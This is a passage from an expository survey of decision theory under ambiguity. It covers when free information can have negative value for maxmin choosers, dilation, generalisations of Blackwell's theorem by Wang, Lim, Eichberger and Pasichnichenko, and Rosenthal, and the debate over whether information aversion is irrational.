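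The dealer now offers to tell the buyer, for free, which workshop made the machine. If the answer is North, the probability that the machine is sound is x, which may be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case the buyer loses 0.4, so a maxmin buyer refuses to buy and gets 0. The same happens if the answer is South. Either answer lowers the buyer's expected payoff from 0.1 to 0, so the buyer would pay up to 0.1 not to hear it. Bradley and Steele work through the same case in *Can free evidence be bad?*, using black and white marbles in two urns.

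Statisticians call this widening of the range after every possible signal *dilation*. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out that dilation conflicts with Ramsey and Good's result that free information is worth having.

Good's theorem still holds for each prior separately. Suppose one committee member is sure that all the sound machines came from North and another is sure that they came from South. Each would value the answer at 0.2 if deciding alone. But if the committee refuses to buy whenever any member expects a loss, it will refuse after either answer. Both members can foresee this, so they would rather not ask.

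A buyer who committed to a plan in advance would do better. The plan "buy whichever workshop it is" yields 0.1 for every x, so under this plan the answer is worth nothing. In advance, the buyer judges the whole plan by its single worst value of x. After the answer, the buyer considers only the worst x for that answer, which is 0 after "North" and 1 after "South". The buyer acts on one of these values each time, although they cannot both be true.

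### Experiments with uncertain probabilities

The dealer's answer is also an experiment whose table is uncertain, since a sound machine comes from North with probability x and a faulty one with probability 1 − x. Wang studies experiments like this, where the table depends on an unknown *setting*, such as how accurate a new medical test is. Wang assumes that the chooser has a single prior over the states and keeps to a plan made in advance, and that the setting does not affect payoffs directly.

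Given a belief about the setting, we can average an experiment's possible tables into a single ordinary table. Wang proves that everyone prefers E to F in every decision problem exactly when, for every belief, F's averaged table is a garbling of E's. "Everyone" here covers anyone who is never worse off when a plan pays more in every setting, including people who maximise expected utility and people who use the maxmin rule.

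E can be better in each setting and still be worse for someone unsure which setting holds. Suppose a device always detects a machine's condition, but its labels may be swapped, while another test is known to be right 90 per cent of the time. The device is better than the test if its labels are known to be correct or known to be swapped, but it is useless to someone who thinks the two cases equally likely.

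The condition can leave ordinary pairs of experiments unranked. Suppose one medical test has rates of false positives and false negatives somewhere between 0 and 2 per cent, and another has a known rate of 1 per cent for both. The theorem does not rank them, because a person who believes the first test's error rates are below 1 per cent would prefer that test. A weaker condition is sufficient to rank experiments for maxmin choosers alone, and they all prefer the test with the known rate.

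Under Wang's assumptions, an uncertain experiment never has a negative value, because an uninformative experiment satisfies the condition for ranking below it. Wang leaves open whether the condition is still sufficient when the prior over the states is uncertain too.

### Choosing after the signal

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, asks when a maxmin chooser can safely wait for the signal before choosing. Lim's example is a regulator deciding whether to approve a policy. In the population researchers studied, the policy's effect is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. In the regulator's own population, the effect may differ by up to 1. The regulator admits only priors under which these differences average to zero. The expected effect is therefore −t in the bad case and t in the good case, for some t between 1 and 3. Approval has an expected effect of 0 under every admitted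 prior.

Suppose the regulator sees data that identify the right case with probability 0.75. The expected effect is −t/2 after bad data and t/2 after good data. The worst case is −1.5 after bad data, where t is 3, and 0.5 after good data, where t is 1. The average of these is −0.5, so a regulator who evaluates approval after each signal values it at −0.5 instead of 0. The gap grows as the data become more accurate and reaches 1 when they are always right.

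Lim traces the gap to a link between the two cases. An admitted prior with an effect of 3 in the good case must have −3 in the bad case, but judging each signal separately ignores this. Lim's condition rules out such links. It groups together states that the data cannot tell apart. All admitted priors must agree on the probability of each group, and the chooser must admit every combination of the distributions allowed within the groups. Lim proves that the sets of posteriors average to the original set of priors if and only if this condition holds.

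The machine buyer's priors fail the condition because North's share of sound machines fixes South's. If the buyer dropped this link and allowed any share in each workshop, the probability of a sound machine would range from 0 to 1 both before and after the dealer's answer. The buyer would refuse from the start, so the answer would do no harm.

Under Lim's condition, the Blackwell order still ranks experiments that cannot distinguish states within a group. One such experiment, E, is at least as valuable as another, F, in every decision problem and for every set of priors that meets the condition, exactly when F is a garbling of E. This is true even though the person chooses after seeing the signal. Lim concludes that people should judge actions signal by signal only when their priors meet the condition.

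### Partial information about states and signals

*Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) imposes no such condition, and information can have negative value in its model. The chooser has one distribution instead of a set of priors, and that distribution may give weight to groups of states. A weight on "Urn I or Urn II" means that the chooser knows only that the answer is one of the two.

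In their example, a person earns 1 for guessing which of two urns is the true one and may first see the colour of a ball drawn from it. Urn I holds 6 green balls, 3 blue ones and 1 that may be either colour. Urn II holds 2 green, 5 blue and 3 that may be either. Seeing the colour raises the value of the guess from 0.5 to about 0.6 for a person who values a bet under complete ignorance at 0.25. Someone neutral about ambiguity would value that bet at 0.5.

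The value of seeing the colour can turn negative if there are ten more balls of unknown colour that could be in either urn. Before the draw, the weight on "Urn I or Urn II" is 1/3. Under the cautious updating rule that Eichberger and Pasichnichenko use, this weight rises to 0.61 after a green ball and 0.59 after a blue one. Someone who values a bet under complete ignorance at 0.1 then expects 0.335 if they see the colour and 0.367 if they don't. Seeing the colour has a negative value for anyone who values such a bet at less than about 0.22 and is neutral about ambiguity in the signals themselves.

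Eichberger and Pasichnichenko also prove a counterpart to Blackwell's theorem for people with this neutrality. E is at least as valuable as F in every decision problem exactly when every posterior of F is a weighted average of E's posteriors and the weights fit the probabilities of the signals, with any weight on a group of signals divided equally among its members. The colour of the ball does not rank above having no signal, because no weighted average of 0.61 and 0.59 can equal 1/3. The theorem is therefore consistent with the colour having a negative value.

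### Seeing the whole distribution of signals

In *Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal 2025), the chooser has no prior and sees how often each signal occurs in a whole population, rather than a single signal. The chooser considers every population that would produce those frequencies and takes the single action whose worst case across those populations is best.

Suppose a dealer offers thousands of machines on an all-or-nothing basis. The share that passes Test B is 1/4 plus half the share of sound machines, so if 40 per cent pass, 30 per cent are sound. Test A certifies half of the sound machines, so it would certify 15 per cent of the stock, which also implies that 30 per cent are sound. For this purchase, Tests A and B are as useful as a perfect test.

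Rosenthal proves that E is at least as valuable as F in every such problem if and only if F = EΓ for some matrix Γ. Garbling has the same form, but the entries of a garbling matrix must be probabilities. Multiplying the table of Test B by a matrix with entries 1.5 and −0.5 turns it into a perfect test. This matrix is not a garbling, because a clerk cannot write "good" with probability −0.5, but the dealer can still apply it by subtracting one frequency from another.

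An equivalent condition is that F cannot distinguish any two populations that E cannot distinguish. This order ranks every pair that the Blackwell order ranks and some others, but it is still partial. The careful inspector, who passes 90, 50 and 10 per cent of sound, slightly faulty and badly faulty machines, ties with one who passes 80, 50 and 20 per cent. Neither can distinguish a stock in which every machine is slightly faulty from one that is half sound and half badly faulty. If the second inspector instead passes 51 per cent of slightly faulty machines, the order does not rank the two.

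Free information never lowers the worst-case payoff here, even though the dealer acts after seeing it. More data can only shrink the set of possible populations, so the range cannot widen. But Rosenthal's proof relies on problems with only one action, where information raises the worst-case payoff without changing what anyone does. Under this order, reassurance therefore counts as a benefit, whereas in the rest of the theory information is valuable only if it can change an action.

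### Is a negative value a defect?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that theories of this kind lead to an aversion to information that most economists would consider absurd or irrational. The workshop buyer pays to avoid hearing a fact they could ignore. The buyer also knows beforehand that they will refuse the machine after either answer, yet buys it without an answer.

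Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that rejecting free information can reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the workshop example, the buyer's ignorance about North and about South cancels out as long as the machine could come from either. The answer removes this protection and leaves the buyer with a workshop they know nothing about. A buyer who expects to be cautious after hearing it therefore has reason not to ask. Bradley and Steele compare this foresight to that of Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows what he will do when he hears the sirens.

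This defence explains why a buyer who will later be cautious should avoid the answer, but not why the buyer should be so cautious later. A buyer who can commit, for example by instructing an agent to buy regardless of the dealer's answer, no longer has this reason to avoid it. But commitment may not remove every aversion to information. Li (2015) studies people whose preferences may depend on how information is revealed. Li proves that those whose later choices match their earlier plans are averse to partial information exactly when their preferences have a property closely related to ambiguity aversion.

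People do behave this way. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko cite a 2023 experiment in which information had a negative value for most of the ambiguity-averse subjects. The experiment does not answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection, which is about what is rational.

Bradley and Steele agree that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, but they blame the maxmin rule, not the use of several priors. They prefer a version of the unanimity rule that excludes an option only if another is better under every prior. After the dealer's answer, this rule allows the buyer either to buy or to refuse. The committee member who is sure that the sound machines came from North therefore expects between −0.2 and 0.3 from asking, depending on what the committee does later, and 0.1 from not asking. Neither option is clearly better, even if not asking costs a small fee. Bradley and Steele prove that their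 rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits it. However, the rule does not give the buyer a complete ranking. For example, it does not rank Tests A and B at a price of 0.40 with priors from 0.5 to 0.6.
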